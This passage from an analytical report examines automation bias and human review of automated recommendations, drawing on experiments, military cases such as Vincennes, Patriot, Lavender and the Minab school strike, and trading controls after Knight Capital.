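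The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing. By the same reasoning, their detection rate would be about 34%. These are rough estimates, and the true rates may be lower because the practice rounds had no time limit. But the estimates suggest that the cadets were better reviewers mainly because they were better at recognising aircraft.

The 45% figure for rejecting right advice, on the other hand, is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals are too large for that. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which gives about 519 trials before any selection, close to the 516 they counted. The "rejections" therefore seem to include trials in which the cadet's first answer was right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to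 reject.

The practice scores allow a rough estimate of how often people rejected right advice when they disagreed with it. If about 258 trials had right advice and cadets were already right in 77% of them, they disagreed with right advice only about 60 times. They changed to the right answer in about 29 of those cases and kept the wrong one in about 30, so they rejected right advice in around half of those disagreements. The same calculation for the public gives about four in five. The two groups may therefore differ greatly, even though their 45% figures are nearly identical. People in both groups would still have rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice, but the ratio among cadets would be about 30 to 20 rather than 229 to 20.

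Kahn and colleagues point out that some of those rejections may reflect people's confidence in their own answers rather than distrust of AI.

Cadets were also more likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they described it as still undergoing testing (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the public. Taking account of such descriptions is sensible if they are accurate, but in the experiment they had no connection with whether the advice was right. If an army exaggerated how well it had tested a system, officers like these cadets could be easier to mislead than the public.

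Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helps explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. In their model, only being a cadet predicted who would follow wrong advice, while knowledge and experience of AI and practice scores did not. The cause could be military training, but it could also be motivation or something else that distinguishes people who choose West Point. The surveys also took place in different years, 2022 and 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, but people's willingness to take advice from an AI may have changed in between.

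The test was easier in several ways than reviewing targets at a headquarters. Participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, a method Green considers promising. Mistakes had no consequences, and cadets earned a tiny bonus on their course mark for finishing the survey, even if their answers were wrong. The advice was wrong about half the time, so participants did not have to stay alert for a rare error. The experiment did not measure omission errors, because a round without advice ended after the first answer.

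The study is good evidence that people can reject a mistake within seconds when they can see the proof, but much weaker evidence that they can catch mistaken inferences from phone records, which a reviewer cannot check by looking at a picture.

### Whether hurry itself increases reliance

Kahn and colleagues could not measure the effect of time pressure, because all ten test rounds had a time limit. Measuring it requires giving people similar tasks with and without a limit, and researchers who have done this report opposite results. Rice and colleagues reported in 2008 that people depended more on automation when time was short. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), Rieger and Manzey reported in 2022 that people relied on it less. Both results are plausible, since a hurried person may accept the advice without checking it or ignore it to save time.

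Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology specialists, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The specialists did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that made substantial errors on about half of the images.

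The researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the share that a type of DNA test requires. They counted automation bias when a specialist working alone had placed an image on the right side of the threshold, but then moved it to the wrong side in agreement with the AI. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. Nineteen cases were under the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make the bias more frequent.

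The countdown may have made the bias more serious. In the cases the researchers counted, specialists' estimates were wrong by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Specialists also gave the AI more weight overall when hurried. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it, their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

That is a modest change, and 19 cases in each condition are too few to rule out a difference in frequency. Some specialists might also have given a different answer two weeks later without any AI, so the 7% may include ordinary inconsistency. Rosbach and colleagues also acknowledge that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from a backlog of cases rather than a countdown.

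The experiment also supports using an aid when time is short. Specialists working alone were off by an average of 13.6 points without a countdown and 15.3 with one. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2 points, so hurried specialists with the aid were slightly more accurate than unhurried specialists without it. But an aid that improves estimates on average can still make some decisions worse. When specialists crossed the 25% decision threshold to agree with the AI, they were wrong 38 times and right 29 times.

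Research on other kinds of pressure is also inconclusive. Goddard and colleagues list workload, task complexity and time constraints among the conditions that influence automation bias, but one study they cite only suggested that high time pressure could push people towards using an aid. Another found that people did better on harder trials, perhaps because they inspected the data more closely.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested 120 people on prescribing tasks of varying complexity, some with interruptions. Participants made commission errors, meaning they followed wrong advice, in 52% to 66% of cases, depending on the condition. Neither complexity nor interruptions affected automation bias. This may be because participants already followed most wrong advice on simple, uninterrupted tasks, which left little room for the error rate to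 rise.

Relying more on an aid when time is short can also be the right choice. Suppose a reviewer is right 90% of the time with a minute to decide but only 70% of the time with ten seconds, and the aid is right 80% of the time. When the two disagree, the reviewer should generally trust their own judgment if they have a minute and the aid if they have only ten seconds. But if an organisation cuts review time from a minute to ten seconds, its reviewers have good reason to agree with the aid, so it can no longer treat their agreement as an independent check.

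### Advice from newer AI and from people

Many of these experiments used alerts, scores or simulated products. A language model can instead give its advice in confident, fluent prose, which may be more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified tested it directly. But physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice in a randomised trial, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*.

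A newer experiment shows how easily such a result can exaggerate the effect of the advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an AI assistant suggested diagnoses while doctors talked to simulated patients. The AI was wrong in 51 of 140 consultations, and the doctor gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of those 51 (57%), which on its own suggests very heavy deference.

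But the researchers also ran the assistant during 120 consultations in which doctors could not see its suggestions. It was wrong in 47 of them, and doctors made the same mistake in 19 of those, or 40%. Seeing the suggestion may therefore explain about 17 of the 57 percentage points. That difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. It is similar in size to the 12 points in Goddard's four older experiments. As in those experiments, doctors would probably have made most of the errors they shared with the machine even without it.

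People may also defer to human advisers about as much as to software. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants made decisions about teachers with the help of a numerical prediction. In all three, participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the third, whose participants were civil servants, they were less likely to follow the algorithm. Similarly, the West Point cadets changed their answer in 6.5% of trials with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice.

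Part of automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice. This gives some support to people who compare targeting software to a commander's staff, since a commander may be just as ready to accept a mistaken report from an analyst. But an analyst cannot produce thousands of recommendations a day. If a commander defers equally to both, the software will lead to more wrong decisions unless it is also much more accurate.

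### Whether a person and a machine beat the better of the two

A review rule is easiest to justify if the person and the machine together do better than the machine alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

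The same team's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an analysis that updates automatically, found the same pattern in October with far more data. Across 1,955 results, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), compared with 0.64 in 2024. Only 171 of these results also included the AI working alone. In those, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the people or the AI alone, whichever did better, compared with 0.23 in 2024. If scores follow a bell curve, the combination's average score would be lower than about 64% of the better partner's scores. The margin of error on the 0.35 figure includes 0.23, so the gap has not clearly grown.

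When the AI is more accurate than the person, this means people on average lower its accuracy by rejecting or changing too much good advice. Skitka's students were a slight exception, but they improved on the aid by less than one event in 100, which would rarely justify the cost of a reviewer.

Results varied greatly between experiments, and almost all of that variation came from real differences between them rather than chance, so the averages do not prove that review is a mistake in any particular job. The researchers could also see afterwards whether the person or the AI had done better, while an army or a hospital often has to choose without knowing. Using both may be less accurate than using the better one alone, but it avoids the risk of relying entirely on the worse one.

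Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally bad. A reviewer who catches 20 errors but rejects 40 correct recommendations lowers accuracy, so the review would appear harmful in an experiment. But the review is worthwhile if acting on a wrong recommendation is more than twice as bad as rejecting a right one, leaving aside any delay.

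## How human review has worked in military operations

In war, outsiders usually learn of a wrong recommendation only after it has led to a death or nearly started a fight, and armed forces rarely publish the errors that reviewers stopped. Known military failures therefore cannot show how often reviewers catch errors, but they can show what reviewers saw, how long they had and why the check failed.

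Reviewers can approve strikes on wrong targets for reasons other than automation bias. The software may only have repeated an old record that would have misled the same person on paper, or the reviewer may have followed a procedure that required almost no checking. Each failure needs its own remedy, because training people to be sceptical of software will not correct an old database and does little for an officer whose unit allows 20 seconds per target.

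### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft and displayed them to the crew. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) treats the case as one of automation bias. She writes that Aegis marked the airliner with the icon of an Iranian fighter jet, and that the crew fired despite contradictory data, such as the fact that a fighter is half the size of a passenger plane.

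The US military's official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, points instead to the crew misreading correct altitude data from Aegis. The ship's data tapes showed that the aircraft had climbed steadily since take-off, in a commercial air corridor, while its transponder sent a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless told the captain that it was descending towards the ship.

The inquiry also traced the fighter label largely to the crew. The sailor who identified aircraft read a military code on his console that the Navy associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. He had probably left his equipment set to the range of the airport at Bandar Abbas, which military and civilian aircraft shared, and picked up a reply from a plane on the ground. He reported an F-14, and his colleagues accepted it. He trusted the reading too readily, but it was a genuine code from a different aircraft. A console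 that clearly showed the source of the reply might have prevented the mistake.

The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats, and the captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings, which seemed to confirm that it was hostile. The inquiry suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data had played a major part.

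The tapes show what Aegis recorded, but not what the people who misread it were thinking. Confirmation bias, the habit of interpreting facts to fit what one already believes, explains the altitude reports better than automation bias does. An order to distrust Aegis would not have saved Flight 655, because the altitude data were among the best evidence that it was an airliner. Crootof finds confirmation bias in two later US strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

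### Patriot batteries, 2003

Deference to a machine played a larger part in Iraq in 2003, when US Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly jets. On 23 March a battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar, and killed its two crew. On 2 April a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system classified the jet as a ballistic missile.

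The soldiers who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, according to Britain's military inquiry. Their system had sent the jet an electronic identification request and received no friendly reply. The soldiers followed the rules for self-defence, but their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. The battery also lacked communications links that might have given them more information about nearby aircraft.

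The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report. It found weaknesses in how the system identified friendly aircraft and how batteries shared information, and it criticised how soldiers operated the system. Patriot worked largely automatically, and the Army trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited an attack by many missiles at once, when nobody would have time to consider each one. But the war involved only nine ballistic missile engagements, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

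When friendly flights far outnumber enemy missiles, an alarm can be much less reliable than the system's low error rate suggests. If Patriot mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile and correctly identified every real missile, it would raise about four false alarms and nine real ones over 41,000 sorties. About three alarms in ten would then be wrong. An operator who had heard that the software was 99.99% accurate could reasonably, but wrongly, assume that almost every alarm was real. The actual risk was harder to calculate, because more than 60 batteries might each observe the same aircraft many times.

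The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training to support this. Telling operators to intervene more often would not have been enough, because a person with one minute to decide, no reply from the aircraft and a screen showing a missile has little evidence for overruling the system. Holding fire is also dangerous if the missile is real. The Patriot crews' actions were partly due to over-trust in the system, but also to their Army training.

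### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported much more deliberate shortcuts. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts the outlet's report that, early in the Gaza war, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system for identifying suspected Hamas members. They did so despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

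The magazine relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The armed groups had no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check would catch almost none of the men Lavender had wrongly marked.

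If the system marked 37,000 people and was wrong about 10% of them, about 3,700 were not militants. Checking each name for 20 seconds would take one person roughly 206 hours. Checking each for an hour would take about 154 analysts working eight hours a day, every day for a month. An army could probably find that many analysts if it considered the check necessary.

According to +972, the military had manually checked a sample of several hundred names and authorised wider use after finding that Lavender was right in 90% of cases. If so, its commanders knew roughly how often the software was wrong and adopted a procedure that would let most of its errors through. An officer who followed that procedure might also have trusted Lavender too much, but correcting that automation bias would have changed little.

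The Israeli military denied the account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was a terrorist, and that the software was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts had to examine independently whether each target met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

The Washington Post gave a somewhat different description in December 2024. It reported that the military had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction by Lavender, and reduced this to one at the start of the war. Even the reduced requirement is stricter than a glance to see whether the target is male. Different units may also have worked differently.

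The public evidence isn't enough to determine which description fits most strikes. Records of what analysts opened before each approval would show whether people did the independent examination that the military says it required. But in both newspaper accounts, commanders relaxed the checks, and neither account depends on officers trusting a computer too much.

### The Maven Smart System in the war with Iran

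The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage for objects of interest. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it has since grown into the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data, satellite images and reports on enemy troops in what Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called "essentially an overlay". Users can move from a possible target to a plan for attacking it in the same program. The software suggests targets and helps staff rank them and match them with munitions and aircraft fuel.

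The design made targeting as simple as using a map. Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that an officer on the project wanted a digital map with white dots, so that a user could click on one, take its coordinates and target it. This convenience makes review harder, because a dot looks the same whether it comes from a photograph taken that morning or a ten-year-old database entry.

Anthropic's Claude is one of the language models in the system. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) cites people familiar with the operations as saying that Claude had become central to the campaign. Accounts differ on what it did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says it quickly scanned and summarised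 documents. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command (Centcom) spokesman, told Manson that AI did the initial screening of data so that human analysts could focus on analysis and verification.

Manson told GZERO Media that people who rely on AI are also "relying on it to make mistakes". The army targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" had little chance of catching them. He or she had so little information about why the software had flagged each target that even a long look might not have revealed an error.

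Older figures suggest that Maven made many errors for reviewers to find. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The system may have improved a great deal by 2026. The figures also cover only the recognition of objects in images, and users can still draw the wrong conclusion about the people inside a correctly identified building or vehicle.

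That may have happened in Syria in 2019. During the US raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander had to judge whether it was a threat in the middle of a raid. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review, so nobody outside it can say how the commander made that judgement.

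#### What 86 seconds per target means

US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That pace shows little about how carefully anyone checked the targets, because several teams can share the work and do much of it in advance. Checking the targets one at a time during those 24 hours would have allowed about 86 seconds for each, while 20 people each working two 12-hour days before the war would have had almost 29 minutes for each.

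A slower campaign does not necessarily allow more careful review. According to CSIS figures cited by Newsmax, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, which would give a single review line three to five minutes for each. But by then the military had probably hit many of the targets it had prepared before the war, and more of the remaining ones may have been newly discovered. Reviewers would have needed more time for these because they had been vetted less beforehand.

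### How a school in Minab stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports two missiles and more than 150 people killed, including at least 123 children. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three missiles and puts the death toll at 165 or more.

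The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016, it was fenced off from the base, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and play markings on the ground. The school also had an online presence for years. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data, still labelled the building as part of the base. Centcom officers reportedly used that label to prepare the coordinates without checking that it was current.

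In 2019 one analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the main database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

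Later checks could have caught the mistake, but none was certain to. US doctrine includes an optional procedure called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab target. Lawyers also review targets, but Just Security points out that a legal review based on the old DIA label would not have exposed the error.

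The Pentagon also had specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose work includes mapping the civilians around a target. Their reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon cut a number of these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that no member of the team reviewed the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Nobody knows whether reviewers would have raised the alarm, but they would have had a good chance of doing so because the site was a school with painted walls and a playground.

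Former officials told Albergotti that human reviewers would normally have looked over the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If the reviewers had noticed something odd, they could have asked for a software comparison of old and new satellite images. But they would have had little reason to ask unless they had already seen a recent image or knew about the school.

The building did not move, and the military had almost seven years after the analyst's note to correct the record, so no one had to make this decision from scratch in 86 seconds. Time pressure still mattered at the end. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, which officials said left less time to make the final list. But a reviewer with an extra hour and only the DIA entry might have approved the same target.

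### Whether AI played a part at Minab

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people, not AI, for the mistake. The compound had probably been on a target list that analysts had compiled over decades, and the military was then using AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. AI might also have caught the mistake, because an internet search or a comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school. According to Just Security, officials had said an AI-assisted mapping tool was unlikely to have caused the error.

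In the fuller account that investigators gave in September, AI did play a role. Staff entered the site into Maven under its old classification, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists, including assessing how each target served the operation's aims, used to take staff hours. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes. Some Centcom personnel also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials said these personnel relied on it too much.

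These accounts are compatible. People created the error, and Maven passed it on uncorrected. The officials' claim about Maven describes both kinds of automation error. Approving a recommendation to hit a school was a commission error. Assuming the intelligence was sound because Maven had raised no warning was an omission error, which may have mattered more at Minab. Reviewers who believe software has already checked the age of the data have less reason to check it themselves.

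It is unclear why the staff believed this. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts confirmed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said users often develop their own understanding of what such tools do. If Maven had no such function, better training could have corrected the belief, though it would not have corrected the database.

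Military officials may prefer to put part of the blame on a contractor's software, while the contractor would rather blame the military's data. The officials who described the investigation were anonymous, and the report that might support their account has not been published.

Staff using the same database without Maven could easily have made the same mistake. In 1999, long before Maven existed, the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after reportedly relying on an outdated map. But assembling a target list by hand would have taken longer and given more people an occasion to look at a photograph of the building. It is uncertain whether any of them would have noticed the mistake, given how many earlier reviews had changed nothing. The error therefore originated in the database, while optional checks and trust in Maven left fewer chances to find it.

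Retired general Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, placed the responsibility on commanders. According to The Decoder, he said there was no excuse for failing to verify the accuracy of intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill its jobs. A shortage of skilled targeteers makes a machine's recommendations harder to review, but it would also make a target list drawn up by hand less reliable.

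A human very probably approved the Minab strike, since the military maintains that people make all such decisions. David Petraeus, a retired general, said on 23 October that he believed a person had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). If he is right, the strike met the minimum that the final-decision view requires. A defender of that view could still say that the failure lay in the earlier checks on which the commander was entitled to rely. But if commanders are entitled to rely on those checks, the checks are essential, and the military treated several of them as optional at Minab.

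### What investigators found and what the military changed

Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March and said a general officer would lead it. The officer came from outside Centcom, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). Officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months by September, but the Pentagon had still not published it by 23 October. CNN also reported that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The US has not publicly accepted responsibility, though Admiral Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

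The most detailed public official finding therefore comes from the United Nations. In September its fact-finding mission on Iran said that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, as the law of war requires, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and in a strike on Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission's report is not binding.

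An earlier legal analysis in Just Security was more cautious about calling the strike a war crime. It said a prosecution for intentionally attacking civilians would probably fail if nobody in the targeting chain knew about the school. But it found the use of years-old data difficult to reconcile with the duty to verify, since the target was a fixed building and anyone could see its conversion into a school in commercial images. It suggested that a court-martial for dereliction of duty would be more realistic if investigators could tie the failure to a particular person. That is hard when so many people handled the faulty data, and it could shift the blame to whoever handled the file last.

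The military has already altered the software. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Bloomberg reported on 22 September that Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes since the strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new checks had caught some anomalies.

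The staff who expected Maven to warn them about old data now have a system that sometimes does. Whether this makes strikes safer depends on how good the warnings are and on what people do when none appears. Suppose ten targets are out of date and staff would find five of them unaided. If they stop looking for themselves and rely on the software, they will miss two when it flags eight of the ten, but six when it flags only four, which is one more than they would miss without warnings.

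Using open-source material is the more promising change, because software that only re-reads the military's own records cannot find a school missing from those records. Maven also cannot correct the main intelligence database, so an old entry stays there for the next system or analyst to use unless a person corrects it after a warning.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In another case during the war, people did catch the error, though very late. CNN reported on 18 September that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese vessel in the Middle East that spring because an intelligence report falsely said it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and called off the operation.

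An analyst at Special Operations Command had entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as an official intelligence report, and circulated the report. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

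The analyst was the first reviewer and seems to have trusted the chatbot far too much. The false identification was new, unlike the Minab error, which came from an old record. The officers who received the report had a document that looked like the ones they normally relied on, so their mistake may instead have been to trust a familiar format and the colleague behind it. Training them to be wary of AI would not have helped if they did not know that AI had produced the conclusion.

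Keating calls the analyst's mistake a textbook example of automation bias, but notes that CNN's account does not explain exactly how the analyst used the AI or how officials found the error. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told him that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident about an assessment while seeing less of its sources.

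The late check worked because someone went back to the source of the claim instead of judging whether the finished report looked plausible. It is unknown how long this took, but people pursuing a ship at sea usually have hours to decide, whereas the Patriot crew had a minute. The stakes also affected the outcome, because boarding a Chinese vessel could have led to a confrontation between nuclear powers, which gave officials a strong reason to look again. They might not have paid the same attention to a report about one building on a list of 1,000.

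There is less evidence for this incident than for Minab. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. One source said it was not the only such case, which is plausible but not enough to estimate how often such cases occur.

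US officials also told CNN that no single set of rules defines how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. If analysts had to label such information and attach the original sources, the next reader could at least repeat the check that stopped the boarding. Three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate both this incident and Minab, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Their letter relies on press reports, so the inspectors would first have to establish what the analyst, the software and the later reviewers each did.

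## Human checks in electronic trading

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US brokerage, made more than 4 million unintended trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second, which was too fast for anyone to approve each one. People in electronic trading mostly work "on the loop", meaning they decide beforehand what the software may do, watch it while it trades and stop it if something goes wrong.

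Advocates of the system-safeguard view recommend much the same arrangement for other fast decisions. Trading firms have used this arrangement long enough to show where it fails.

### How people and automatic limits divide the work

Most professional trading now uses algorithms, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator. An algorithm may decide whether to trade, when, at what price and in what quantity. One common type splits a large order into small pieces and sends them to the market over several hours, so that a big sale does not push the price down all at once.

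Before an order leaves the firm, other software checks it against limits. A price collar blocks an order priced outside a set range. Further limits cap the value of an order, the number of shares in it and the number of messages the firm can send to an exchange.

Some of these limits are hard blocks, which stop an order and cannot be overridden by the trader. Others are soft blocks, which show a warning and let the trader continue. ESMA says firms using algorithms must have hard blocks, and strongly recommends soft ones as well. It expects trading, risk and compliance staff to set the hard limits together, and traders should not be able to get round a limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones.

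Exchanges have their own defences, such as pausing trading when a price moves too sharply. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, requires exchanges in *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions* to have arrangements for managing volatility and for making members operate a kill switch. A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders at once, but it cannot reverse trades already made.

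Under EU rules, a firm may send an order that its own limits have blocked only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk department must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. Software must also switch off a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on.

These reviewers can be thorough because they see few cases. Suppose limits stop five of a firm's 100,000 orders in a day. Reviewing those five for ten minutes each takes 50 minutes, while reviewing every order for ten seconds would take about 278 hours.

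### What the American and European rules require

The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. As codified in *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), it applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their controls must be reasonably designed to reject orders that would break preset credit or capital limits, exceed sensible limits on price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Surveillance staff must receive trade reports immediately, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Each broker chooses its own limits. The rule does not require a person to approve individual orders, and it sets no deadline for alerts.

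The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), numbered 2017/589, covers the people who monitor trading in more depth. Firms must monitor all their algorithmic trading in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them. Firms must also be able to cancel any or all of their outstanding orders immediately. Risk and compliance staff must have enough skill to follow up alerts and enough authority to challenge traders, two of the conditions for a reviewer under the independent-judgment view.

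Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU. The FCA Handbook's current version, *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk function to monitor it. If the firm sets up an independent function for this, that function's staff must not report to the trader. Exchanges must also monitor trading, and the FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations* gives them the same five-second deadline for alerts. After an alert, staff need only respond "in a timely manner", which could mean seconds or several minutes.

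Some firms have a trader authorise orders before the software sends them. They might argue that this puts them outside the rules on algorithmic trading, which the EU defines as involving "limited or no human intervention". ESMA rejects this argument in a non-binding briefing because an algorithm has still determined part of the order. The US Department of Homeland Security, by contrast, cited human review as a reason not to apply safeguards.

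Software that only tells a trader about an opportunity falls outside the definition, as long as the trader does not use an algorithm to carry out the trade. The regulation's preamble also exempts software from its testing requirements if it only makes investment decisions and people execute the resulting orders by non-automated means. A program that recommends shares to a fund manager is probably the closest equivalent in finance to one that recommends targets to a commander. It can be exempt from the stricter rules because a person acts on its advice, much as semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the Pentagon's senior review.

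### Knight Capital, 2012

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an SEC settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes Knight's failure. Knight had a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012 the firm installed new code on the router so that customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

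That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, so orders carrying the flag started the old function on the eighth server. Power Peg had originally relied on a counter to stop it once an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, and Power Peg no longer stopped automatically.

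The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before trading began at 9:30. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived. The SEC concluded that including them in the firm's monitoring could have prevented the disaster.

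When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could stop orders. The firm's main risk monitor raised no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. The monitor also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account mixed trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

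Knight had no procedure for halting the router, and its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

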